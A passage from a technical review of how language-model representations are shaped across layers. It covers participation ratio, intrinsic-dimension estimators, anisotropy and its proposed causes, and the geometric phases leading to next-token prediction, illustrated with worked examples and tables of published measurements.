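The researchers measured this in six models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Changes in the first token's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the theorem's bound on entropy almost matched the measured entropy. When the researchers removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The text gives these figures in bits, but the graphs are labelled as normalised entropy. The figures are probably fractions of the maximum, since even 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of only 1.4.

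This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the measured drop. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose that the middle layers compress information, keeping a few dominant directions and discarding redundancy. The theorem doesn't support this, because it doesn't limit how widely the remaining tokens spread. A cloud that leaves out the first token can look very different. For example, the participation ratio rose towards the middle layers in the last-token clouds that Chun and colleagues took from Llama 3.

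Clouds made only of first-token vectors have a low dimension for another reason, which is that the vectors differ little from each other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, where the first token's vector abruptly grows longer and becomes nearly the same for every input.

Length can dominate the variance of a cloud of whole prompts too. In a study of how Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, represents false and impossible statements, one component held 92.2% of the variance and was almost entirely vector length. When vectors point in similar directions, differences in length spread them along a shared line, which becomes one large component of the covariance. A share of 92.2% limits the participation ratio to between 1.17 and 1.18, however the remaining variance is distributed. Yet a probe on the model's activations separated necessarily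 false statements from merely false ones on held-out topics with an AUROC of 1.00. That test had only 15 statements of each kind, but it shows that a participation ratio near 1 is a poor guide to what a classifier can read. Scaling every vector to the same length before computing the covariance removes the variation in length.

### Counting coordinates from the distances between neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is a local quantity, so its estimators use only the distances between nearby points. They rely on the fact that volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. If points are spread evenly and the radius around one of them doubles, the number of neighbours within that radius doubles on a line, quadruples on a plane, and grows about a thousandfold in ten dimensions.

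In 2004, Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this idea into a formula. For a point x, let T₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, T₂ to the next, and so on up to the k-th. If the density is constant nearby, the closer neighbours are scattered at random within a ball of radius T_k. In m dimensions, the logarithm of T_k/T_j then averages 1/m over those neighbours. Taking the average from the data and inverting it gives the estimate:

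m(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, where j runs from 1 to k − 1

For neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, with k = 3, the logarithms of 2/1 and 2/1.5 are 0.69 and 0.29. Their average is 0.49, so the estimate is 1/0.49, or 2.04. Inverting the average biases the estimate upward. Dividing the sum of the logarithms by k − 2 instead of k − 1 corrects this under the formula's assumptions. The correction halves the estimate when k is 3 but lowers it by only 5% when k is 20. Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points and over k from 10 to 20.

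The original Levina–Bickel estimator averages local estimates of dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes a later change by MacKay and Ghahramani, which averages the inverses of the local estimates and then inverts the result. If half the points give 5 and half give 20, the original method gives 12.5 and the revised one gives 8. Two papers that both name the Levina–Bickel estimator can therefore report different dimensions for the same data.

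The two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ to the two closest points. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, designed it so that the density has to be constant only over a very short range. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour can lie anywhere in a d-dimensional ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is the ratio of two volumes, or x⁻ᵈ. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵈ, whatever the density. The procedure is:

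1. Compute μ for every point and sort the values.
2. For the i-th smallest of N values, set F = i/N, the fraction of values up to that one.
3. Discard the largest 10% of the values.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

The third step matters because a few extreme ratios can ruin the fit. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 6.05 using all the points and 22.16 after discarding the 10% with the largest ratios. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the fitted line with the formula N/Σ log μ. Both versions depend heavily on the points being randomly placed. In groups A and B, every point's two nearest neighbours are at exactly the same distance, so every log μ is 0 and the estimated dimension is infinite.

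These estimates and the participation ratio respond to different features of the cloud. Levina and Bickel tested a five-dimensional normal distribution and raised the correlation between its coordinates, which stretches the cloud along one direction. At a correlation of 0.5, the participation ratio is down to 2.5, but their estimate stayed close to 5 until the correlation was very near 1. One massive token also has little effect on TwoNN, because it adds only one ratio to hundreds or thousands of others.

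### Errors in intrinsic dimension

Strictly, intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution that produced the data, not of a finite set of points. Binnie and colleagues point out that a sufficiently twisted curve can pass through any such set, which would make every data set one-dimensional. Estimating the dimension therefore requires assumptions about how smooth the distribution is.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 points from a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points but rose with more points, because neighbours were then so close together that the noise affected their distances. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range of sample sizes where the estimate stays constant.

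The estimates are too low when the true dimension is high. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested both methods on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew as the true dimension rose. The number of coordinates in the surrounding space made little difference. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. In 40 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes about a trillion times as many points. The paper therefore treats its TwoNN values as lower bounds.

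Noise can make that interpretation wrong. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 noisy points from spheres with one to eight dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were 2 to 18 times too high, including an estimate of 18.7 for a one-dimensional shape. Noise probably explains much of this. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points are about 0.013 apart, while noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves a point by about 0.28, so its nearest neighbours depend mostly on the noise. The errors exceeded a limit set in advance, so the paper draws no conclusions from its estimates of intrinsic dimension. Chun and colleagues also found that TwoNN overestimated the dimension of noisy data.

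Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) cites earlier work in which TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimates correlated highly, but both methods assume locally constant density and both underestimate high dimensions. Studies typically find values near 40 for the last tokens of many prompts, which is in the range where this error is large. Comparing layers or data sets is safer than interpreting the absolute numbers, provided that the sample size and noise are similar.

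### Counting the directions that separate labels

Variance and intrinsic dimension are both calculated without labels. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure intrinsic dimension separately from the number of directions that distinguish right from wrong answers. They estimate intrinsic dimension by applying the Levina–Bickel formula to all the representations together. To count the directions, they use partial least squares, which finds those whose coordinates have the greatest covariance with the label. They train separate classifiers on the first one, two, three or more of these directions and compare their AUROC on held-out questions. The best number of directions was between two and eight, depending on the model.

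This count depends on the amount of labelled data as well as on the model. With few examples, a classifier can fit noise in the extra directions and do worse, even if those directions contain some information. The number of groups matters too, because the centroids of K groups differ along at most K − 1 directions. With two groups, that is one direction, although differences in spread or shape can make further directions useful.

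In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) project an image classifier's representations of two classes onto random subspaces. They find how many dimensions a subspace needs for a flat boundary to separate the classes at least half the time. They then use theory to convert this number into an effective dimension, which gives more weight to the points that determine the boundary. The participation ratio weights all of a class's points equally, so it can stay the same for both classes while they become harder to separate.

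A direction that separates labels may have no effect on the model's output. Cho and colleagues tested for an effect by training a rotation of the residual stream, then swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between a correct and an incorrect example. If the swap reverses the prediction of correctness, those coordinates are enough to control it. The method counts causal directions, and this count can differ from the number of directions useful to a classifier.

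## How unevenly the representations point

Dimension measures describe how a cloud of representations spreads, and most ignore where it lies. In most language models, the cloud lies well to one side of the origin, so even unrelated tokens have vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers call this anisotropy and often describe it as a narrow cone. They also use "anisotropy" for a different condition, in which the cloud is centred on the origin but stretched along a few directions.

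### Measures of anisotropy

The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs of representations. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically within about 0.016 of zero, so even an average of 0.1 indicates a shared direction. For the eight points of groups A and B, the average over all pairs is 0.83.

A related measure is the length m of the mean vector after every vector is scaled to length 1. For A and B, m is 0.92. It carries the same information as the average cosine over all pairs of n vectors, which equals (nm² − 1)/(n − 1) and is close to m² when n is large. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) skips the scaling and divides the length of the mean vector by the average length. For A and B, this gives 5/5.43, also 0.92.

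The partition-function measure uses the sum

Z(c) = Σ exp(c · x), over all vectors x

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) computes Z for unit vectors c along the cloud's main directions, without subtracting the mean. The measure is the smallest value divided by the largest, and a result of 1 means no main direction is favoured. When the vectors x are the columns of the unembedding matrix, Z is the denominator of the softmax function. For A and B, Z is 38 upwards and 1,510 to the right, so the measure is 0.03. One weakness is that a main direction has no sign, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Using left instead of right gives 0.002.

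The share of the top component is the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance. Subtracting the mean, or mean-centring, affects it differently from the others:

| Measure | A and B | After mean-centring |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.83 | −0.14 |
| Length of the mean unit vector | 0.92 | 0 |
| Partition-function isotropy | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Share of the top component | 0.85 | 0.90 |

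Centring makes the cloud more even by the first three measures but slightly less even by the fourth, because the gap between the groups now dominates. The average cosine of −0.14 is −1/7 and reflects only the number of points. Abrahao rejected average cosine as a sign of neural collapse because of the same effect. An average cosine near zero after centring is therefore weak evidence that a cloud spreads evenly. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses IsoScore alongside average cosine for this reason. IsoScore is 1 when the cloud spreads equally across all dimensions, and shifting the mean does not change it.

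### Narrow cones in language models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared two early transformer language models, GPT-2 and BERT, with ELMo, which uses an older recurrent design. In GPT-2, the average cosine between 1,000 randomly sampled words was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended to become more anisotropic with depth, meaning that their vectors pointed in more similar directions, though BERT's next-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which uses a word's spelling but not its context, was not anisotropic.

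The cosine similarity between two representations has to be compared with the average for random words. A cosine of 0.95 between the same word in two contexts seems to show that the model made little use of the context, but if random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than a typical pair of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average at each layer. After that correction, words in the same sentence were no more similar in GPT-2 than words drawn at random.

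Newer models show the same pattern. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages of 0.86 to 0.99 for random pairs across 21 models, at the layers where each model's languages shared the most.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella measured the position of the cloud of representations directly. They averaged the residual vectors for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens to get one centroid per token, then compared the mean of the centroids with their spread around it.

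| Model and layer | Distance of the overall mean from the origin | Average distance of centroids from the overall mean | Ratio of spread to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-2, 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2, 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 7 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 1.09 |
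| Gemma-2 2B, 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

If the vectors have similar lengths, a ratio r corresponds to an average cosine of about 1/(1 + r²). GPT-2's ratio of 0.8 in the middle layers gives an average cosine of 0.61, and its last layer gives 0.92. The middle-layer value is close to the 0.6 that Ethayarajh found, but the match is only rough because centroids leave out the variation between different uses of one token. In the table, GPT-2's cone narrows because the offset grows elevenfold from layer 1 to layer 12, while the spread grows only about fourfold.

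Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, found the same trend using individual tokens in six BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models. They split the mean squared length into the squared length of the mean and the total variance. For A and B, this split is 30 = 25 + 5. The mean's share generally rose with depth. A smaller share of the variance came from differences between tokens, and a larger share came from differences between uses of the same token.

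### A shared mean or a few large coordinates

One explanation for anisotropy is that all the representations drift in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, tested this by checking whether layers with a longer mean vector also had a higher average cosine. They found no significant relation in GPT-2 or in several speech and vision transformers, and concluded that drift does not always explain anisotropy.

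This test is flawed because the length of the mean matters only relative to the lengths of the vectors, which also change between layers. The formula for m implies that a high average cosine always comes with a shared mean direction. A shared mean therefore describes the cone, and the cause of the cone is still unknown.

The shared direction may lie mostly along a few coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can measure how much each contributes. In groups A and B, the first coordinate contributes 0.85 to the average cosine of 0.83, and the second contributes −0.02. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three "rogue" coordinates often dominated cosine and Euclidean distance in models such as GPT-2 and BERT. A single coordinate accounted for about 76% of the expected cosine in GPT-2's last layer. Massive activations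 are a related but more extreme phenomenon that occurs at only a few tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the model's behaviour. They recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The effect varies by model. Adler and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the residual stream came from differences between tokens. Near the input of GPT-2, standardising raised this share from 40% to 90%, because the large coordinates had hidden those differences. At layer 4 of Gemma-2, it lowered the share from 52% to 32%, because the large coordinates in that layer help tell tokens apart.

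A model can also use large coordinates directly. If a coordinate has the same large value for every input, it adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. This amount can differ between tokens, making some more likely by default. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues found that many modern models use such coordinates in the last layer to predict frequent words by default. The other coordinates can counteract this default when the context calls for a different word. Deleting the large coordinates may therefore improve a similarity measure while removing something the model uses.

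### Rare tokens and the optimiser

An older explanation starts from the loss function. In many models the unembedding matrix is the embedding matrix transposed, so each token has one vector for both input and output. At each training step, the gradient pulls the correct token's vector towards the last representation h and pushes all the others away from it. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so training repeatedly pushes their vectors away in similar directions.

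Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this account is incomplete. Plain gradient descent moves token i's vector in proportion to (1 − pᵢ)h if i is the correct token and −pᵢh if it is not, where pᵢ is the token's predicted probability. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the moves sum to zero and the mean of the vectors does not change. For example, if the correct token has probability 0.6 and the two others have 0.3 and 0.1, the moves are proportional to 0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h.

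Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, breaks this balance. It divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the researchers found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. A token that is 100 times rarer therefore takes steps about ten times larger for the same gradient. If the least likely token in the example takes a step ten times larger, its move becomes −h, and the three moves add up to −0.9h instead of zero.

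To test this, the researchers trained models with Coupled Adam, which uses the same average for every token. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the mean embedding fell from 82% to 3% of the average embedding length, and partition-function isotropy rose from 0.10 to 0.83. This is good causal evidence because only the optimiser's treatment of the embeddings changed.

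However, it explains only an offset in the embedding matrix, and most of the residual stream's offset arises later. In GPT-2, the overall mean of the token centroids is only 2.4 from the origin at layer 0 but 34.8 at layer 1. Larger models also don't always have a larger offset in their embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared the input embeddings of six models and found that those of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times more anisotropic than those of the next most anisotropic model, even though the six included the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

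### The attention mechanism

Godey and colleagues reasoned that if rare tokens caused the cone, models that work with characters or bytes should mostly lack it. They found significant anisotropy in at least one layer of every such model they tested, and the models that used characters or bytes for both input and output seemed to have even more. Every layer of every speech transformer they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2.

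They then added the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer. The outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. As the added vector grew longer, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. The researchers suggest that training favours such sharp attention, and that anisotropy arises as a by-product. They gave a later version of the work a firmer title, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024).

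The exceptions they found count against a strict reading of that title. One vision transformer, MiT, was isotropic in every layer, and another, ViT, had low average cosines throughout, so attention does not always produce a cone. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested were also isotropic.

Models without transformer attention can also be anisotropic, as Ethayarajh found with ELMo. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that replaces attention with a running state. These states are not the model's residual stream.

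Attention direction alone does not determine anisotropy either. Ethayarajh's comparison suggested that models with bidirectional attention are less anisotropic than those with only left-to-right attention. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) tested this by enabling bidirectional attention in Sheared-Llama-1.3B. Average similarity was higher at every layer than in the left-to-right version, contrary to the paper's prediction.

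### Learning dynamics

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of anisotropy in how training reinforces directions. They assume that representations near a given centre lie close to a smooth, curved surface. A point that moves a small distance t along the surface moves only about t² away from the tangent plane. The gradient of a weight matrix is proportional to its inputs, so tangent directions receive updates of order t and the others receive updates of order t². If t is 0.1 and the curvature is moderate, the tangent updates are about ten times larger. Later layers then rely more on the tangent directions, which strengthens the next round of updates.

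The argument works best where t is small, and the researchers expect t to be small for frequent tokens. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens did vary less between training checkpoints, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and variation. In two EuroBERT models, however, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1.

The main prediction was tested on ten models. For each layer, the test compared the gradient's energy along the main directions of the activations early in training with its energy along an equal number of other directions. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the ratio was 21 in the first 30% of training and 2.3 in the last 30%. The ratio usually fell during training, though in the middle layer of ModernCamemBERT it rose from 66 to 337.

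Part of this result follows from the method. The main directions are those in which the activations vary most, and a gradient proportional to the activations will tend to be large there whether or not the surface is curved. The researchers compared them with an equal number of other directions but did not match the variance. They also centred the activations before measuring, which removes the offset that produces a high average cosine. Their account may therefore explain why a few directions hold most of the variance, but it does not directly explain the offset.

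### Whether anisotropy does harm

Anisotropy makes some similarity measures misleading. In the example, (4, 2) has a cosine of 0.99 with (6, 2) from its own group and 0.60 with (4, −2) from the other. After centring, the cosines become 0.60 and −0.60, which clearly separates the groups.

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes a less obvious error. Many studies average a text's token vectors before comparing texts, which makes longer texts look more alike whatever they contain. Averaging n tokens keeps their shared mean but shrinks their individual deviations by a factor of about √n. If the deviations are independent and equal in length to the shared mean, two single tokens have an average cosine of about 0.5, while two averages of 25 tokens have a cosine of about 0.96.

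Some measures are much less sensitive to centring. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* includes one based on which vectors are nearest neighbours by cosine, and centring changed it by only 0.003 on average. Nearest neighbours depend on the order of the cosines, which can stay nearly the same even when the vectors lie in a narrow cone and all the cosines are compressed.

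In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) examined whether anisotropy harms the model itself by testing three ways to remove it during fine-tuning. Cosine regularisation penalises similar output embeddings, spectrum control makes the singular values of the output matrix decay more slowly, and a flow model learns an invertible map to an evenly spread space.

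On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, they applied these methods to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with three runs per setting. Only two of the many comparisons showed a significant improvement. With spectrum control, the models gave the same answer to every question on some tasks. Spectrum control also lowered scores in translation and summarisation, even though it made the output matrix almost perfectly isotropic by a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

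| Task | Isotropy before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English–Romanian translation (BLEU) | 0.88, 1.00 | 26.2, 22.9 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 0.89, 1.00 | 22.8, 16.3 |
| News summarisation (ROUGE-1) | 0.95, 0.99 | 38.2, 37.4 |

Ding and colleagues' results support their advice against using calibration to improve performance. The results are weaker evidence that isotropy itself does harm, because spectrum control alters a matrix that has already been trained, which could disrupt the model for other reasons. In translation and summarisation, cosine regularisation changed neither isotropy nor the BLEU and ROUGE-1 scores, which measure overlap with reference texts, so those results can't show whether isotropy affects performance. Coupled Adam, which keeps the embeddings nearly isotropic from the start of training, mostly left the loss unchanged or slightly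 lower.

Calibration rarely helps, possibly because the representations are already isotropic within clusters. Ding and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cai and colleagues, which found isolated clusters that were isotropic inside, although the whole space was not. Group A, for example, spreads equally in both directions around its own centroid, so its top component holds 50% of the variance, compared with 90% for the whole centred cloud. The top component's share is a better check here than average cosine, because centring a cluster tends to bring its average cosine near zero whatever its shape.

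Clusters also limit how isotropic a whole cloud can be. If groups A and B each stay round, the combined cloud can have equal variance in every direction only if their centroids coincide. With more groups, the combined cloud could be isotropic if the centroids were spread evenly over the available directions. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that strict isotropy can conflict with clustering and linear classification, and other work in which preserving or increasing anisotropy during training often improved performance.

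## How the geometry changes between the middle layers and the output

A cloud of representations usually has more dimensions in the middle layers than near the input, and then fewer towards the output. Many papers call this later drop "compression". The word can mean a lower dimension, a smaller spread relative to vector length, fewer possible outcomes, or a loss of information about the input. These changes do not always occur together.

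### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five models have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Each cloud contained the last-token representations of 10,000 short sequences from books, Wikipedia or the Pile, a mixed collection of text. The estimator was a version of TwoNN that can use more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

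In four of the models, the dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension then rose again near the output in every model. This second peak was usually smaller than the first, but in OLMo it was as high. Shuffled text gave low values at all layers, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. Both results suggest that the peak reflects something the model has learned about language.

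Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers to read properties of the text from each layer. Around the peak, the classifiers got worse at recovering the input's length and words, but reached roughly their best accuracy at detecting swapped words, incoherent sentences and events in an implausible order. Classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there. OPT provides the most useful evidence because both its peak and these changes came late. But the researchers did not test whether altering the dimension would change the classifiers' accuracy, so the peak may only accompany this processing.

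Later studies found similar profiles. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* applied TwoNN to 50,000 Wikipedia sequences of 100 words and found a middle-layer peak in every model, with a second, later peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports maximum intrinsic dimensions of 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 hidden dimensions. This agreement may come partly from TwoNN's tendency to underestimate high dimensions, which makes point clouds of different dimensions look more alike.

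The largest replication, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, covers 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. For most models, the peak was near the layer where projecting the representation onto the vocabulary first gave a confident answer. The rise and fall were clearest in the feed-forward networks' outputs and more gradual in the residual stream, so measuring what each layer adds can exaggerate how sharply the stream itself changes.

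### Longer vectors and smaller relative spread

Raw distances often give the opposite impression from dimension, because they can keep growing up to the last layer. The main reason is that the vectors themselves get longer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that each layer's update δ is nearly at right angles to the existing vector h. For an exact right angle, Pythagoras' theorem gives

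‖h + δ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖δ‖²

so every update makes the vector longer. An update 30% as long as h adds 4.4% to its length, and 30 such updates make it 3.6 times as long. Growth is not inevitable, since an update of this size with a cosine of −0.15 to h would leave the length unchanged.

If two points move from (4, 2) and (4, −2) to (10, 3) and (10, −3), the distance between them grows from 4 to 6, but relative to their length (their distance from the origin) it falls from 0.89 to 0.57. The distances that Adler, Byers and Crovella measured for the centroids of frequent tokens allow the same calculation for real models. In the table, length is approximated from the offset of the cloud and the spread around its mean.

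| Model and layer | Approximate length | Spread | Spread divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 6 | 70 | 44 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, 10 | 120 | 68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 396 | 115 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 7 | 76 | 56 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 13 | 115 | 66 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 20 | 232 | 139 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 26 | 509 | 281 | 0.55 |

In GPT-2, the raw spread grew 2.6-fold between layer 6 and the last layer, while the relative spread fell by more than half. In Gemma-2, the raw spread grew fivefold from layer 7, but almost all of the fall in relative spread came before layer 13. Relative spread is the better guide to the output because the final normalisation removes differences in length.

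### Three phases of next-token prediction

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni also studied which directions in the residual stream carry information about the next token. The unembedding matrix reads middle layers poorly, so the researchers trained a correction for each layer:

h′ = (I + A)h + b

Here I is the identity matrix, and A and b are chosen so that normalising h′ and applying the unembedding matrix gives probabilities close to the model's final ones. A singular value decomposition of A finds the input directions that the correction changes most. The leading directions span what the researchers call the predictive readout subspace. They compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers by averaging the cosines of the angles between them.

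They did this for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The similarity between neighbouring layers rose, stayed nearly level and then fell, which gave three phases:

| | Seeding Multiplexing | Hoisting Overriding | Focal Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Similarity of neighbouring subspaces | Rises | Nearly level | Falls |
| Final top token found with the correction | 20–35% of positions | Up to about 56% | Still rising |
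| Final top token found without it | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

The effective rank of the residual stream rises during the first phase, peaks near the end of that phase and stays roughly constant through the second phase, apart from a modest dip in one small Qwen model. In the third phase, the updates become up to ten times longer. The rank of the updates also falls in seven of the eight models, so most of what the last layers add lies along a few directions.

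Lombardo and colleagues interpret the phases as steps in choosing a token. The first layers add several candidates, the middle layers raise one above the others, and the last layers put it into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. In deeper models, most of the extra layers belong to the second phase, which grows by about 0.9 layers for each layer added in Qwen2.5 and 0.6 in OLMo2.

The change in readability is good evidence that the last layers turn the representation towards the output. The exact boundaries are less certain, because the method always places one breakpoint in each half of the network. The final fall in similarity could have a simpler cause. Near the output, the unembedding matrix needs little correction, so A may be small and its leading directions poorly determined. Neighbouring subspaces would then look different even if the useful information had barely moved.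 No interventions were made to test whether the phases perform the functions they are named for.

### Competing endpoints

Another approach is to track each representation through the layers to its final value. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) recorded the last token's vector after every layer for 1,024 passages of 256 tokens. They used two Gemma models, two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A passage's endpoint is its vector after the last layer, before the final normalisation. The endpoints of the other 1,023 passages serve as alternatives.

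An alternative is a competitor at a given layer if it is closer to that layer's vector than the passage's own endpoint is. The number of competitors must be zero at the last layer, where the vector is the endpoint, so only how the count reaches zero across the earlier layers is informative.

In all six models, the own endpoint was closer than the average alternative from the first layer onwards, but many individual alternatives, or competitors, were closer still. By Euclidean distance, five models had hundreds of competitors through much of the network. The own endpoint was closer than average in the early layers partly because the residual stream carries forward the identity of the last input token. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of alternatives from passages ending in the same token were competitors by cosine distance, compared with 6% of those from passages ending in other tokens.

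In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the direction of the vector moved towards its endpoint while the Euclidean distance hardly changed. To see how this is possible, let r be the length of the current vector x, R the length of its endpoint y, and c the cosine between them. Expanding the squared distance and dividing by R² gives

‖x − y‖² / R² = (r/R)² + 1 − 2(r/R)c

The right-hand side equals 1 whenever r/R = 2c. For example, if c rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while r/R rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the angle to the endpoint falls from 84 to 66 degrees, but the distance to it stays exactly R because the increase in length cancels the effect of the smaller angle.

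Slightly better alignment between a representation and its own endpoint can remove most competitors. If the alternative endpoints point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.01 with its own endpoint leaves about 267 of 1,023 alternatives closer to the representation, while a cosine of 0.05 leaves fewer than one on average. Real endpoints are far from random, and assuming random directions for Gemma-7B gave competitor counts that were typically wrong by a factor of about 80. Mudarisov and colleagues reduced this to about 1.3 by fitting a distribution to the mean and covariance of the endpoints' directions.

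The competitors also change from layer to layer. Under cosine distance, new ones entered even while the total was falling, with especially steady turnover in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This rules out a straight path to the endpoint, by a short argument. An alternative yⱼ is a competitor if the relevant margin is negative:

Euclidean margin = ‖x − yⱼ‖² − ‖x − y‖² = 2x · (y − yⱼ) + ‖yⱼ‖² − ‖y‖²

cosine margin = x · (y/‖y‖ − yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖)

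Both margins are linear in x, so each changes at a constant rate as x moves along a straight line to y. Neither margin can be negative at y. If an alternative is not a competitor at some point on the line, its margin is zero or above both there and at y, so it can't be negative in between. Alternatives can therefore stop being competitors as x moves toward y, but no new competitors can appear.

Few people would expect dozens of non-linear layers to produce a straight path in thousands of dimensions, so the entries are more interesting as evidence that the model reverses some earlier comparisons while becoming more specific overall, though they don't imply that it keeps an explicit list of candidates.

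Under Euclidean distance, there were almost no entries into the set of competitors for much of the network. The formula for the margin may explain this. When x is short, the first term is small, so the margin depends mostly on the lengths of the endpoints. The early competitors are then mainly the shorter endpoints, whatever their direction, and the set changes little until x grows.

### What compression means

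The number of competitors can fall without the cloud shrinking, or even without the competitors becoming more similar to one another. In an example by Mudarisov and colleagues, the number of competitors falls from three to two along a straight path, but the average cosine distance within the group rises from 0.42 to 0.50 because the endpoint that leaves was close to one of the others. In their measurements of whole layers, the spread relative to vector length changed differently in each architecture.

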